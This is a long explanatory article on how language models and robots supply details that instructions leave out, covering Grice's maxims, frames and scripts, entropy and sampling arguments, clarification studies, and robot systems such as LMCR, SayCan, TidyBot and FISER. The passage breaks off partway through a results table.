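# How language models fill in details that instructions leave out, and what happens when they do not say so

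## What do ordinary instructions leave out, and why?

"Pour me some water" is an underspecified instruction because it leaves out something that affects whether the result is what the person wanted. *Enabling Robots to Understand Incomplete Natural Language Instructions Using Commonsense Reasoning* (Chen, Tan and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of someone saying this to a robot that holds a bottle of water and has a cup, a plate, a pair of scissors and some bell peppers on the table in front of it. The instruction leaves out where to pour the water. A human helper would reach for the cup without noticing that anything was missing. The robot has to supply the destination itself, and whatever it chooses is a filled-in detail, which is a value, object, limit or purpose that the system supplied and the person did not state.

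People leave the same gaps when they make requests to software in everyday language, and much of that software now runs on a language model. A language model is a program that assigns probabilities to sequences of words. It learns these probabilities from large amounts of text and writes by repeatedly choosing a likely next word. An agent is a language model that acts through tools over many steps, for example by running commands, editing files or placing orders. Its harness is the software around the model that gives it information, runs its tool calls and determines when to consult a person. Both robots and software agents also need grounding, which means tying words to particular objects, places or files. The robot has to find the cup on the table, and a coding agent may have to find out which of six files is "the config".

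### Why people leave things out

The classic account is the philosopher Paul Grice's *Logic and Conversation* (1975), which treats talk as a cooperative activity and proposes maxims that cooperative speakers follow. Two of them concern quantity. Speakers should give as much information as the exchange requires, and no more. Grice compares this to repairing a car, where someone who needs four screws expects the helper to hand over four, rather than two or six. He had doubts about the second maxim, since surplus information may only waste time, and a later maxim about relevance may already rule it out. But he also saw that surplus information can mislead, because hearers look for a point in it. Most people told to "pour me some water, into the cup and not over the scissors" would wonder whether someone had poured water over the scissors before.

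Piantadosi, Tily and Gibson (2011), in *The communicative function of ambiguity in language*, gave the idea a mathematical form. The linguist Noam Chomsky had pointed to ambiguity as a sign that language is not well designed for communication. They argue the reverse. Their measure of a listener's uncertainty is Shannon entropy:

H[M] = −Σ P(m) log₂ P(m)

The sum runs over the possible meanings m, P(m) is the probability that the speaker intends m, and the result is in bits. Context, which here includes the surrounding talk, the physical scene and general knowledge of the world, changes those probabilities. H[M|C] is the average uncertainty that remains once the listener knows the context, and it is smaller than H[M] if context carries any information about meaning.

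If all four objects on the robot's table were equally likely destinations for the water, identifying the right one would take 2 bits of information. Suppose instead that the listener knows what people usually do with water, and so gives the cup a probability of 97% and each of the other objects 1%. The uncertainty falls to about a quarter of a bit, so adding "into the cup" tells the listener almost nothing new. Efficient speakers leave out what the context already supplies, which makes their sentences look ambiguous to anyone who reads them out of context.

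The same paper's second argument is that reusing easy words saves effort. Short, common words are easy to say and process, but there are only so many of them. If two meanings rarely turn up in the same setting, such as a run in baseball and a run in a pair of tights, speakers save effort by using the easy word for both. Word counts in English, German and Dutch fit this argument, since shorter and more frequent forms had more meanings. The military alphabet gives up some of that ease for clarity, because "Alpha" and "Bravo" take longer to say than "A" and "B" but are easier to understand over a bad radio line.

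Both arguments assume that working out the meaning takes the listener little effort. Piantadosi and colleagues quote the linguist Stephen Levinson's claim that "inference is cheap, articulation expensive". When the inference fails, the speaker has to clear up the confusion, which can cancel out the effort saved. The entropy argument also assumes that speaker and listener have similar probabilistic models of language and the world and are equally able to use context. That is a modest assumption for two people in a kitchen, but much less certain for a person and a language model. A model that assigns the 97% probability to the wrong object will complete the sentence just as readily.

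The efficiency argument also covers only information that the context supplies, and people leave out much that it does not. Some users underspecify to save time and others because they are unsure what they need, according to *Contextualized Evaluations* (2024), a study of how to judge answers to vague queries. *RealSWE* (2026), an evaluation of coding agents on realistic requests, adds that users may not recognise the value of a detail or may be unclear about the behaviour they want. *SWE-chat* (2026), which analyses real sessions with coding agents, describes "vague requesters" who underspecify the task and leave decisions to the agent. The most common type of user, however, was the "expert nitpicker", who keeps a steady goal and corrects the output closely.

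These omissions look the same in an instruction but call for different responses. If someone has a particular cup in mind, a listener could work out which one. If they have not yet decided, there is no intention for even a skilled listener to find. If they have left the choice to the listener, they may be content with any sensible value.

### Frames, scripts and defaults

Much of the vocabulary for describing how listeners supply missing details comes from a theory developed by artificial intelligence researchers in the 1970s. Minsky (1974), in *A Framework for Representing Knowledge*, proposed that memory holds a data structure, called a frame, for each stereotyped situation, such as a living room or a child's birthday party. A frame has slots for the particulars, and each slot normally holds a default value. Someone who hears "John kicked the ball" imagines a ball of some size, colour and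 weight, though the sentence gives none of these. Better evidence can easily replace the defaults.

Minsky described defaults as stereotypes that are often useful but sometimes counter-productive, and he expected them to have the most influence where outside influences on a choice are weak. The word has nearly the same meaning for language models, though no programmer fills in the slots. A default is the value a model tends to supply when nothing in the request or the situation determines it.

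Schank, in *Using Knowledge to Understand*, applied the idea to routines. His version of a frame is a script, a standard chain of events in a familiar situation. In the restaurant script, a customer goes in, finds a table, orders, eats, pays and leaves. This script explains why a story can mention "the waitress" without introducing her. It also lets a reader or a program add steps that the story skips. If a man went into a restaurant and ordered a hamburger, for example, he probably sat down. Schank and Abelson (1975), in *Scripts, Plans and Knowledge*, described a program, SAM, that could use scripts to understand stories. Schank acknowledged that someone with no experience of a situation has no script for it, and has to borrow from similar ones or work out a plan.

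Psychologists then tested whether people have such scripts. Bower, Black and Turner (1979), in *Scripts in Memory for Text*, asked Stanford undergraduates to list what people generally do in one of five everyday situations. The 33 students who wrote about restaurants mentioned actions 730 times, and only four of those mentions were of an action no one else listed. The agreement is striking, but the group was homogeneous, so it is weak evidence about people who eat in other kinds of places.

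Their memory experiments bear more directly on unstated details. Students read stories that mentioned some actions from a script and left others implied. Afterwards, they tended to remember implied actions as stated ones. So people also fill gaps without keeping good track of what they added.

### Four kinds of missing information

The robot's instruction left out an object, but a request can also omit a purpose or a price limit. *LHAW* (Pu, Lee and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for agents on long tasks, sorts these gaps into four kinds, based on which missing details made agents fail or act in different ways.

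| Kind | What is missing | Example | What stays open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | The result, or what counts as finished | "Write the summary" | Who will read it, and how long it should be |
| Constraint | A limit, threshold or method | "Book a reasonable flight" | The budget |
| Input | The file, source or tool to work from | "Use the latest dataset" | Which dataset, and where it is |
| Context | Background needed to interpret the request | "Send the report to the team" | Which team, and whether by email or chat |

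These categories overlap. The robot's cup could count as an input, because the task requires it, or as context, because anyone in the room would understand it. The kind of gap still affects where a system might look for the answer. A camera or a file search can often find a missing input, but the traveller may be the only one who knows the budget.

A sentence is ambiguous when its wording allows two or more readings. "Andrei looked at the green bag with a telescope" is ambiguous because the telescope may be in Andrei's hand or in the bag. "Don't spend too much" has only one reading but is still underspecified, because it leaves out what not to spend. Both examples come from *Do Pre-Trained Language Models Detect and Understand Semantic Underspecification?* (Wildenburg, Hanna and Pezzelle, 2024), which treats ambiguity as one kind of underspecification.

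Pu and colleagues use "underspecification" more narrowly, only for requests that lack critical information, and put requests with several valid readings in a separate class. *Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) also separates the two. The broader usage is useful because one word covers every case in which the listener must add something. But the distinction matters when comparing results, because a test of ambiguity may include no requests that lack critical information.

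A careful reader can find the competing readings of an ambiguous request in its words, but an omitted detail leaves no such trace. For example, nothing in "book a flight" shows that a budget is missing. A vague placeholder can still be worse than a blank. When Pu and colleagues replaced a detail with a phrase like "the file", agents often made confident and incorrect assumptions. The researchers suggest that deleting the detail entirely may make it easier for an agent to recognise that something is missing.

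### How common the gaps are

*On Overcoming Miscalibrated Conversational Priors in LLM-based Chatbots* (Herlihy, Neville and colleagues, 2024) gives the most direct estimate for chatbots. The researchers drew 600 English queries at random from OpenAssistant, a public collection of chatbot conversations, and had a language model classify them. The model classified more than 23% as severely underspecified, meaning that they left out at least one important factor and were hard to answer well without it. One person wanted parking near 72nd Street, and another wrote that a friend had almost stopped talking to them and they did not know why. A separate label covered smaller omissions that still allowed a good answer.

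That figure depends heavily on what the classifier counts as important rather than minor. *Contextualized Evaluations* gives the example of a request to summarise recent work on mRNAs, which leaves open the length, the audience and the choice of papers, but which many different summaries would satisfy. The same study contrasts it with "best team in the league", which barely allows a meaningful answer. The figure also depends on the sample, since many OpenAssistant users had experience with prompting, and Herlihy and colleagues conjecture that novices leave out more.

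*Who is the richest club in the championship?* (Huang, Barlacchi and Pezzelle, February 2026) gives a newer count, for test questions instead of conversations. It used a classifier on 3,824 questions from four widely used question-answering benchmarks. The share marked as underspecified ranged from 15.9% in TriviaQA, a set of quiz questions, to 53.4% in FRAMES. The question in the title, which comes from one of the four benchmarks, does not specify which championship, which year or what "richest" means. The answer key has Manchester City. OpenAI's GPT-4o answered Leicester City, which is defensible if "the championship" means the Championship, the second tier of English football.

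The range is rough because the classifier reached 71% accuracy on labels from earlier datasets and 77% on a smaller set that an expert had checked. Some of its classifications look mistaken. For example, it flagged a FRAMES question about the vaccine for the disease that killed a Hungarian composer's father, because the cause of death is disputed. The dispute makes the question hard, but the person asking hasn't left anything out, so the 53.4% is probably too high.

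The missing details affected the answers. After a second model rewrote the flagged questions to supply them, GPT-4o's score on one benchmark, HotpotQA, rose from 34.6% to 51.8%. The rewriting model had access to the correct answers, so this is an upper bound on what better wording could achieve. On the quiz questions, one of the two models tested did slightly worse after the rewriting.

The 2024 estimate is still the better guide to what people type to a chatbot. Neither count covers the longer tasks people now give to agents.

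### Three possible responses

When instructions leave a gap, a system can fill it and act without telling the person it has done so, which is called silent completion. It can instead make a stated assumption, filling in the detail and telling the person either before or after acting on it. Or it can ask a clarifying question and wait for the answer before doing that part of the task. The robot might pour the water into the cup without comment, mention that it is using the cup on the table, or ask whether the cup is the right place.

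Real answers do not always fit neatly into these categories. Herlihy and colleagues give the example "Is my outfit appropriate for the event?" A chatbot can reply with a long list of answers, each stating a different assumption about the dress code, fabric or colour. It can also ask a long series of questions about height, trousers and favourite colour. Either way, the user has to read or type a lot to get a simple answer.

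Among people, it is usually polite to fill in details without mentioning them, and a helper who announced every choice of cup would be tiresome. But Grice's maxims also cover manner, or how people say things, and in his matching example from practical work he expects a partner "to make it clear what contribution he is making". A guest can see which cup the water went into, but a traveller who receives a booking confirmation cannot see that the agent took "reasonable" to mean under $400 unless the agent mentions it. Asking first would avoid the problem, but a question that takes a few seconds in a chat is more disruptive in the middle of a long task. Pu and colleagues list the interruption to the person, the delay until they reply, and the loss of trust when an agent asks too much.

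*How Specific Do I Need to Be?* (2026) uses almost the same categories for the behaviour of deep research agents, which answer complex questions by searching for and combining information. The categories are "Ask", "Assume" and "Unaware", the last for agents that answer without explicitly recognising that the query is underspecified. "Unaware" was the most frequent category for every agent in the study. It does not exactly match silent completion, because an agent can either miss a gap or detect it and fill it without saying so. In both cases the user gets the same answer, with nothing to show which parts were guesses.

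## How does a language model supply the missing detail?

The robot told to "pour me some water" used a method that Chen and colleagues called Language-Model-based Commonsense Reasoning, or LMCR. It looked for a gap in the instruction, listed the objects that could fill it and scored each one. Each step is a separate piece of software, so it is much easier to see where the missing word comes from than it is with a present-day chatbot.

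### Filling a slot

Speech recognition first turns the spoken instruction into text. A parser then converts the text into a verb frame, which consists of a verb and labelled roles for the things the action involves. Pouring has two roles, the theme (what the robot pours) and the destination. For the water instruction, the parser produces (pour, Theme: water, Destination: ?), where the question mark shows that the destination is missing. LMCR can detect this gap only because its designers decided in advance that pouring needs a destination.

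A depth camera and an object detector supply a list of nearby objects. LMCR puts each object into the empty role in turn, and a simple rule turns each completed frame into a sentence, such as "pour water to the cup". Chen and colleagues also tried stringing the bare words together, as in "pour water cup", but full sentences generally worked better.

A language model then scores each sentence using the chain rule of probability:

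p(u₁, …, u_T) = Π p(u_t | u₁, …, u_{t−1})

Here u₁ to u_T are the words of the sentence. The formula multiplies the probabilities of each word given the words before it. The model was a small neural network trained on about 14,000 descriptions of steps in cooking videos and more than 150,000 recipes. The researchers also tried ELMo and BERT, which were more advanced at the time, but saw no significant difference.

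Suppose the model gives "pour" a probability of 0.01 as the first word, then 0.1 to "water", 0.05 to "to" and 0.4 to "the". These probabilities multiply to 0.00002. All four candidate sentences start with these words, so their scores differ only because of the last word.

| Last word | Probability of that word (invented) | Score of the sentence | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| cup | 0.03 | 6 × 10⁻⁷ | 83.3% |
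| peppers | 0.004 | 8 × 10⁻⁸ | 11.1% |
| plate | 0.002 | 4 × 10⁻⁸ | 5.6% |
| scissors | 0.00001 | 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 0.03% |

LMCR picks the object with the highest score, the cup, and passes that choice to the software that moves the arm. It does not use the last column. If someone takes the cup away, the peppers have the highest score, and the robot pours water over them. LMCR always gives an answer, even when the best score is low or the runner-up is close. Chen and colleagues left it to future work to add dialogue for cases where the system cannot make a confident decision.

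Like the efficiency argument, the scoring rule relies on the idea that people leave out what is obvious to the listener. If they do, the right object should be the one that makes the most probable sentence.

To test the system, the researchers paid online workers to rate the plausibility of complete instructions from 1 to 5. Each test scenario had six candidates, one with an average rating above 4 and five with averages below 2. Across 11 kitchen verbs, LMCR chose the plausible candidate 70% of the time, compared with 15% for random choice. The next-best method, at 62%, counted how often two words appeared in the same sentence of the training text and adjusted for how common each word was.

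LMCR's lead came from verbs such as "fill", where it scored 94% against 62% for the word count. The word count did better on five of the 11 verbs, including "pour", where it scored 74% against LMCR's 60%. Much of the common sense in this test therefore seems to be knowledge of which words go together. The test was also easier than a real kitchen, because the researchers left out candidates with middling ratings and gave every scenario exactly one good answer, whereas a real table may have two suitable cups or none.

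### From slots to next words

Later robot planners kept the idea of scoring a list of possible actions, but an ordinary chatbot or coding agent has no verb frame and no separate step that marks a role as empty. It reads the request x and writes a response y one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word:

p(y|x) = Π p(y_t | x, y₁, …, y_{t−1})

LMCR used this same chain rule to compare finished sentences, whereas current models use it to write new ones. The model fills in a missing detail when it writes a token that depends on that detail. If someone asks an agent to "book a reasonable flight" and the agent searches with a price limit of $400, it has filled in a budget. The model produced the "400" by the same kind of calculation as every other token in the search command.

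Doing without slots makes these models far more flexible, since a verb frame can have only the gaps its designers foresaw. In *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs*, Gur-Arieh, Wang and Fazelpour (2026) describe a parent asking whether a film is "appropriate" for their child and an employer asking for the most "qualified" candidate. Neither request has an empty role, but any answer depends on a standard the person did not state. They call it "ambiguity collapse" when a model settles on one of a word's several legitimate interpretations, bypassing the discussion through which people would normally work out its meaning. They accept that a model often has to pick an interpretation to be useful.

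A language model has no separate step for marking a gap in its instructions, but its internal activity can still reflect one. In *Sparse Neurons Carry Strong Signals of Question Ambiguity in LLMs*, Zhang, Duan and colleagues (2025) trained probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity, on three small open models. Using activity from before the model had written anything, the probes distinguished ambiguous questions from clear ones with 91% to 97% accuracy. Sometimes a single neuron carried most of the signal. By changing the activity of these neurons, the researchers could shift a model from answering directly to asking for clarification or declining to answer. However, the clear questions included details such as times and places, so the probes may have picked up on wording as well as ambiguity.

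*Knowing When Not to Answer* (Kamiński, Galyukshev and colleagues, 2026) checked for this problem on newer open models. On maths problems with a missing quantity, its probes did far better than a classifier that used only the words, but they did no better than that classifier on conversations in which a user revealed a task piece by piece.

The researchers then connected a probe to a switch that made the model ask a clarifying question whenever the probe detected a gap. Information was missing in 74% to 88% of the cases where the switch fired, compared with 54% to 58% for a switch that fired at random. Yet across four models, the final results were not reliably better than without a switch. A switch that fired exactly when information was missing did only slightly better than the probe. Kamiński and colleagues conclude that most of the remaining problem lies in how models use the clarification.

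### A sum over unstated details

The filling-in can be written as a formula. Let z stand for the detail that the person left out:

p(y|x) = Σ p(z|x) p(y|x, z)

The sum runs over every possible value of z. The first term, p(z|x), is the probability of that value given the request and everything else the model can see, including earlier messages and files. The second, p(y|x, z), is the probability of the response if that value is the right one. The formula follows from the rules of probability, so it applies whether or not the model calculates anything like these two terms.

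*Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) uses a version in which z is the user's whole intent, and calls the two terms inference and execution. A model that executes tasks very well once they are clear can still produce the wrong result because it inferred the wrong task.

Suppose a model is told to "send the report to the team" and, to use invented numbers again, gives email a probability of 55%, a chat message 35% and a shared folder 10%. Suppose also that each reading leads to one obvious action. A system that always takes the most likely action will send an email every time. It would send the same email if the model had given email a probability of 99%, so the team can't tell from the email that the other readings had a combined probability of 45%.

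Many systems add some randomness instead of always taking the most likely token. A setting called temperature controls how much. The system raises each token's probability to the power 1/T, where T is the temperature, and rescales the results to add up to 1. A temperature of 1 leaves the probabilities unchanged, and lower temperatures make the most likely token even more likely. If the choice between email, chat and folder came down to a single token, a temperature of 0.2 would raise email from 55% to about 91%. Even at a temperature of 1, the person normally sees only one response, which doesn't show how likely the alternatives were.

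The alternatives also fade as the model writes. By Bayes' rule, the probability of each reading after the first few tokens is proportional to its original probability multiplied by the probability of those tokens under that reading:

p(z | x, y₁, …, y_t) ∝ p(z|x) p(y₁, …, y_t | x, z)

Chat messages almost never begin with "Subject:", so once the model has written that word, it is very unlikely to produce a chat message, and the rest of the text follows the conventions of an email. The finished message is consistent throughout, even if the model was about as likely to start a chat message instead.

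### What people usually mean

A model estimates z from its training and from evidence in the conversation. In *Task Ambiguity in Humans and Language Models*, Tamkin, Handa and colleagues tested how well models use such evidence. They showed people and models sentences such as "The duck is in the canyon", each labelled X or Y. This sentence mentions both an animal and an outdoor location, so its label alone cannot show which one determines the label, but more labelled examples gradually make this clear.

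Over a series of 20 examples, OpenAI's text-davinci-002, a 2022 model trained with human feedback, identified the intended task better than the human participants did. All the models fell well short of an ideal learner that answers perfectly as soon as the examples rule out the alternatives. People still did best when a written instruction named the relevant feature. The tasks were artificial, but the results show that even older models could use evidence about what a particular person wanted.

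When there is no such evidence, the model has to rely on what people in general tend to mean. Liu and colleagues describe this as aligning with the "average user". Suppose that 60% of people who write "send the report to the team" want an email and 40% want a chat message. A model that always chooses email is right 60% of the time overall, but it is wrong every time for someone whose team uses chat for everything. A record of how that person sent their last five reports would probably help them, but a more accurate estimate of the 60% would not.

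Liu and colleagues go further and argue that larger models cannot solve the problem because the missing information is not in the conversation. This is true of details that nothing in the conversation reveals, though a model could still ask for them. Their experiment supports the argument less than it seems to, because the models usually had all the information they needed by the end of each conversation. When instructions were split over several messages instead of given in one, the score of OpenAI's GPT-5.2 fell from above 90% to 48.5%. It rose to 72.6% when a second model used lessons from earlier failures to rewrite each conversation as a single clear request. Much of the loss therefore came from how the model put the pieces together, and an early guess that it failed to revise could have the same effect.

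Training on human preferences can concentrate the probabilities further. People compare responses, and the model learns to produce the sort they prefer. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) cites evidence that people tend to prefer responses the untuned model already considered likely, even when the alternatives are equally correct. A model that learns their preferences perfectly will therefore also favor conventional answers.

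Liu (2026), in *The Alignment Tax*, measured the narrowing by asking small open models each question ten times and grouping the answers by overlap in wording. All ten answers fell into one group on 1.0% of questions for the base version of Qwen3-14B, which had not been trained to follow instructions, and on 28.5% for the version trained as an assistant. The effect varies widely between models, and the rate for the assistant version of Mistral-7B was only 1.0%. These were ordinary factual questions rather than underspecified requests, so the figures show a general loss of variety. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, however, reports that some models give overly varied answers after training on example responses.

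### Ten programs, one interpretation

Developers of coding tools often check whether a request is clear by giving it to a model several times. If the resulting programs behave differently, the request probably left something unspecified. In *Underspecification does not imply Incoherence*, Richter and Papadakis (2026) tested whether the request is clear when the programs behave the same.

The researchers used MBPP, a collection of beginner-level Python tasks, each with a description and a set of tests. One of the original tasks asks for the maximum value in a list that mixes whole numbers, decimals and text. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently wrote programs that returned the largest number, whether whole or decimal. The tests accepted only the largest whole number, but the description did not mention this requirement.

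In the main experiment, the researchers used three reworded versions of 378 MBPP tasks, with descriptions made ambiguous, incomplete or contradictory. Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-4.1-mini and Qwen3-32B, all released in 2025, wrote up to ten programs for each description at a temperature of 0.8. Two programs counted as the same if they gave identical outputs on every test input. All ten programs were the same on 50.3% to 73.0% of the tasks, depending on the model and the type of rewording. With 25 programs per task, the range was still 23.8% to 61.6%.

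The programs can agree with each other and still have the wrong interpretation. On 23% to 55% of the reworded tasks, all ten programs behaved identically and all ten failed the tests, compared with 10% to 11% on the original descriptions. The highest rates are partly due to contradictory descriptions, which may make the original intention impossible to recover. For GPT-4.1-mini, the rate was 49.7% on contradictory descriptions but 23.0% on ambiguous ones.

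These failure rates probably overstate how often models misread ordinary requests, because the researchers tested descriptions that other people had deliberately damaged. Some programs may also have failed because of coding mistakes rather than wrong interpretations. That seems likely for LiveCodeBench, a set of harder competition problems. Even with the original descriptions, 18% to 32% of its tasks produced ten matching but incorrect programs, and the underspecified versions barely changed that share. It is more certain that on at least half of the altered MBPP tasks, all ten programs matched, so comparing them would not have revealed a problem with the description.

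The researchers also simulated a coding assistant that asks a question only when its programs disagree, with another language model playing the user. On the ambiguous tasks, this raised GPT-4.1-mini's success rate from 36.4% to 51.3%, still below the roughly 76% it achieved with the original descriptions. When the first ten programs agreed on a wrong interpretation, the assistant never asked. Even when it did ask, the question could be about the wrong detail. If two incorrect programs differ only in how they handle an empty list, the assistant will ask about empty lists and not about the mistake they share.

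### Why agreement is weak evidence

The sum over unstated details shows why agreement between samples can mislead. If each reading leads to one behaviour, the probability that ten samples all agree is Σ p(z|x)¹⁰. Suppose 60% of the people who write a certain request mean one thing and 40% mean another. If the model's probabilities matched that split, ten samples would agree only about 0.6% of the time. If the model instead gave one meaning a probability of 97%, the samples would agree about 74% of the time, although the request would be just as unclear. Agreement measures how concentrated the model's probabilities are, which may be very different from how far its users agree.

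Ten samples are also too few to rule out a less likely reading. If all the alternatives together have probability ε, the chance that k samples miss every one of them is (1 − ε)ᵏ. With ten samples, that chance falls below 5% only when ε is above roughly 26%, so ten matching programs are compatible with a one-in-four chance that the next will behave differently. Richter and Papadakis calculate that lowering this bound on ε to 1% would take about 300 samples per task, at a cost of more than $391 for the 378 MBPP tasks with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Extra samples would reveal more of the model's alternatives, but they would not correct a model that gives the intended meaning almost no probability.

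The same problem appears outside coding. In *Why Don't You Know?*, Goloburda, Vashurin and colleagues (2026) took 539 factual questions that each had a single correct answer and removed the information needed to identify it. The five models they tested mostly chose one interpretation and answered with apparent confidence. Standard measures of uncertainty, including several based on how well a model's sampled answers agree, tended to be lower for these unanswerable questions than for clear questions that the models got wrong.

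Disagreement can also mislead, because a clear request can have many correct answers. "Name an animal that lives in the desert" is an example. If a model divides its probability equally among N correct answers, each has a probability of 1/N, and a score based on the answer's probability gives an uncertainty of log N, which grows with the number of correct answers. Goloburda and colleagues found that asking some models to state their confidence gave a better indication that a question was ambiguous. They did not test reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering.

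A more direct test is to vary the missing detail itself. The method in *Decomposing Uncertainty for Large Language Models through Input Clarification Ensembling* (2023) generates several clarifications of a request, adds each one to the original and compares the answers. It measures ambiguity as the difference between two entropies:

ambiguity = H[average of the answer distributions] − average of H[each answer distribution]

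If the clarifications make no difference to the answers, the two terms are equal and the result is zero. If each clarification leads to a different confident answer, the first term is large and the second is small. For the mixed list, one clarification could be "count only whole numbers" and another "count decimals too". The resulting programs would differ, even though all ten programs written from the original description behaved the same way. The method still depends on a person or model proposing the right clarifications. If nobody suggests that "maximum value" might exclude decimals, this test will also fail to detect the gap.

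## What does a robot gain from filling in the gaps?

A robot that could not supply missing details would need someone to spell out every action. Ahn, Brohan and colleagues (2022), in *Do As I Can, Not As I Say*, tested something close to this on a mobile robot in an office kitchen. The robot's control software had learned short commands such as "pick up the apple". When the researchers gave it 101 everyday requests directly, it completed none. A version that matched each request to the most similar command it knew completed 9%, all of them requests for a single action. With a language model to work out the steps, the robot completed 74%.

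People can talk to a robot that fills in the gaps as they would to a human helper. Someone who says "I spilled my coke, can you bring me something to clean it up?" has not said which object to fetch or where to find it. To give a complete instruction, they would have to know which commands the robot understands and what is in the kitchen, and it might be quicker to get a sponge themselves.

Ahn and colleagues also tested whether more explicit requests helped. One group of 15 requests used ordinary verbs, as in "compost the apple". A matching group described the movements, as in "pick up the apple and move it to the trash". The system planned all 15 of the ordinary requests correctly and 14 of the longer ones, so describing the movements gave no advantage over speaking naturally.

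That system dates from 2022, and two later methods date from 2023 and 2024. All three are now outdated, but each clearly shows where a robot can get a different kind of missing detail.

### A step that is both useful and possible

The 2022 system, SayCan, gives the robot a fixed list of skills, each with a short description such as "find a sponge". It scores every skill by multiplying two probabilities:

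score = p(ℓ | i) × p(success | s, ℓ)

Here i is the person's instruction, ℓ is the description of the skill, and s is the current situation. The first probability comes from a language model, Google's PaLM, and measures how likely the description is to be the next line of a plan for the instruction. The second estimates how likely the robot is to succeed if it tries the skill now. The method multiplies the two because a skill helps only if it is the right one and the robot manages to do it.

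SayCan gets its success estimate for picking things up from a value function, a neural network that predicts from the camera image whether an attempt would work. The network learned by trial and error in a simulated kitchen, with a reward of 1 for each success and 0 for each failure. For other skills, SayCan uses simpler rules, such as assuming that the robot can always put an object down.

Suppose someone reports the spilled coke while the robot is across the room from the sponge. The probabilities below are invented, except for the 0.1 that SayCan always assigns to stopping.

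| Skill | Useful for the request | Likely to succeed now | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pick up the sponge | 0.50 | 0.02 | 0.010 |
| Find a sponge | 0.30 | 0.90 | 0.270 |
| Find a coke can | 0.15 | 0.90 | 0.135 |
| Done | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.005 |

The language model alone would give the highest score to picking up a sponge that is out of reach. With the combined score, the robot goes to the sponge first. SayCan then adds "find a sponge" to the text of the plan and scores all the skills again. Picking up the sponge now scores well for both usefulness and feasibility. The process repeats until "done" has the highest score.

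SayCan chose a correct plan for 84% of the requests in the kitchen where the robot had practised, and carried out 74% of them successfully. In a real office kitchen, it chose a correct plan for 81% and carried out 60%. Without the success estimates, it chose a correct plan for 67% of the requests in the practice kitchen. The setting was fairly simple, with 15 objects and five places, and the robot had the objects' locations in advance.

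The success estimate helps the robot choose actions it can carry out, but it is little help in working out what the person wants. If there is a Coke and a Pepsi on the counter and someone asks for a soda, the robot can probably pick up either, so the choice depends on which one the language model favors. SayCan was weaker on requests with vague nouns, such as "bring me a fruit". It planned 67% of these correctly and completed 47%. It also had trouble with exclusions, such as a request for a snack that isn't an apple.

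Three raters judged each plan and each video of the robot, and a request counted as a success if two of them agreed that the robot had achieved it. Any fruit could therefore count as "a fruit", so these figures do not show how often people got the fruit they had in mind. Ahn and colleagues also gave the language model examples that encouraged it to guess. In one, a person asks the robot to throw away "my drink", and the plan begins with finding a Sprite can. The person never mentioned Sprite, but the plan does not mark it as an assumption.

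A variant of SayCan had the language model write a short explanation before it chose a skill. If someone asked for snacks, it might explain that it would bring jalapeño chips and an apple. The researchers added this step to improve planning, but it would also let a person object before the robot set off.

### Rules from one person's habits

Many people will accept any soda, but they are likely to care more about where their shirts go. Older tidying robots either needed a person to specify a place for every object or relied on where people generally put things. *TidyBot* (Wu, Antonova and colleagues, 2023) used a language model to infer one person's rule from a few examples.

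Suppose the person says that a yellow shirt and white socks go in the drawer, while a dark purple shirt and a black shirt go in the closet. The system writes these placements as code and prompts the model to complete a comment that summarises them. The model writes that light-coloured clothes go in the drawer and dark ones in the closet. It then uses this summary to place new items, so black and navy socks go in the closet, and a white shirt and a beige shirt go in the drawer.

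Without the examples, the same model put both pairs of socks in the drawer and both shirts in the closet. All four choices were wrong for this person, though plenty of people would make the same ones.

The researchers tested the method on 96 written scenarios, each with four to ten example placements and the same number of new objects.

| What the model used | New objects placed correctly |
|---|---|
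| Common sense only | 45.6% |
| The person's examples, without a summary | 78.5% |
| The person's examples, summarised by the model | 91.2% |
| A summary written by a human | 97.5% |

The 45.6% is probably lower than it would be in a typical home, because Wu and colleagues deliberately included many different ways of sorting things. The other figures are more informative. Writing the rule down raised accuracy by almost 13 percentage points over using the same examples directly, and a better rule raised it further. Because the rule is an ordinary sentence, the person could also read and correct it before the robot starts.

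The summary also made the robot's visual task easier. Its image classifier only had to tell light clothes from dark ones, rather than identify navy socks. It chose the right category for 95.5% of the objects, compared with 70.7% when choosing among the names of the individual objects in the scenario.

On a real robot, the system put away 85.0% of 240 objects correctly. The overhead camera found 92.5% of the objects, the classifier was right about 95.5% of those, and the arm succeeded with 96.2% of the correctly classified ones. These rates multiply to 85%, so the three steps account for all the failures, and the language model's rule always led to the right place once the robot had the right category. However, each room held only ten objects, and the researchers had programmed in the positions of the drawers and boxes.

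Wu and colleagues also ran a user study with 40 people from their own institutions. Participants saw one person's example placements and two ways of putting away new objects, and were asked which fitted the examples better. They preferred TidyBot's placements in 46.9% of 960 comparisons and those of the strongest rival method in 19.1%, and had no preference in the rest. They were judging on a screen how well placements matched someone else's habits. Both methods inferred where objects should go, so the study cannot show how much effort people save compared with giving full instructions, or whether they think the saving is worth an occasional misplaced object.

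### Inferring the purpose first

TidyBot's user has to provide the examples, but a robot that shares a room with someone can also learn from what they are doing. *Infer Human's Intentions Before Following Natural Language Instructions* (Wan, Wu and colleagues, 2024) describes a person tidying a room who asks a robot, "Could you pass that from the sofa?" The words don't identify the object, but the person has just put several books into a box, so they probably want a book.

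The FISER method splits the problem in two. A model first uses the scene, the person's past actions and the request to predict a specific task, such as handing over a particular book. It then plans the robot's movements. An optional earlier step predicts which part of the person's own plan the request serves, such as getting all the books into the box.

The researchers tested this on HandMeThat, a set of text descriptions of household scenes with four levels of difficulty. Level 1 requests are unambiguous. At level 2, the person's earlier actions reveal the goal. Level 3 also requires reasoning about why the person chose those words. For example, a room may have books all over it but only one coat, which is on the sofa with one of the books. A request for something "from the sofa" then suggests the book, because someone who wanted the coat would not need to say where it was. At level 4, there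 is not enough information to determine what the person wants. For example, they may want one more piece of fruit for a picnic from a refrigerator that holds several kinds.

The main comparison used small models that Wan and colleagues trained from scratch on these tasks. The table gives the percentage of requests completed.

| Level | Predicts actions directly | Infers the task first | Infers the person's plan, then the task | Humans |
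|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 77.7 | 89.0 | 72.0 | 100 |
| 2 | 55.3 | 74.0 | 74.0 | 80 |
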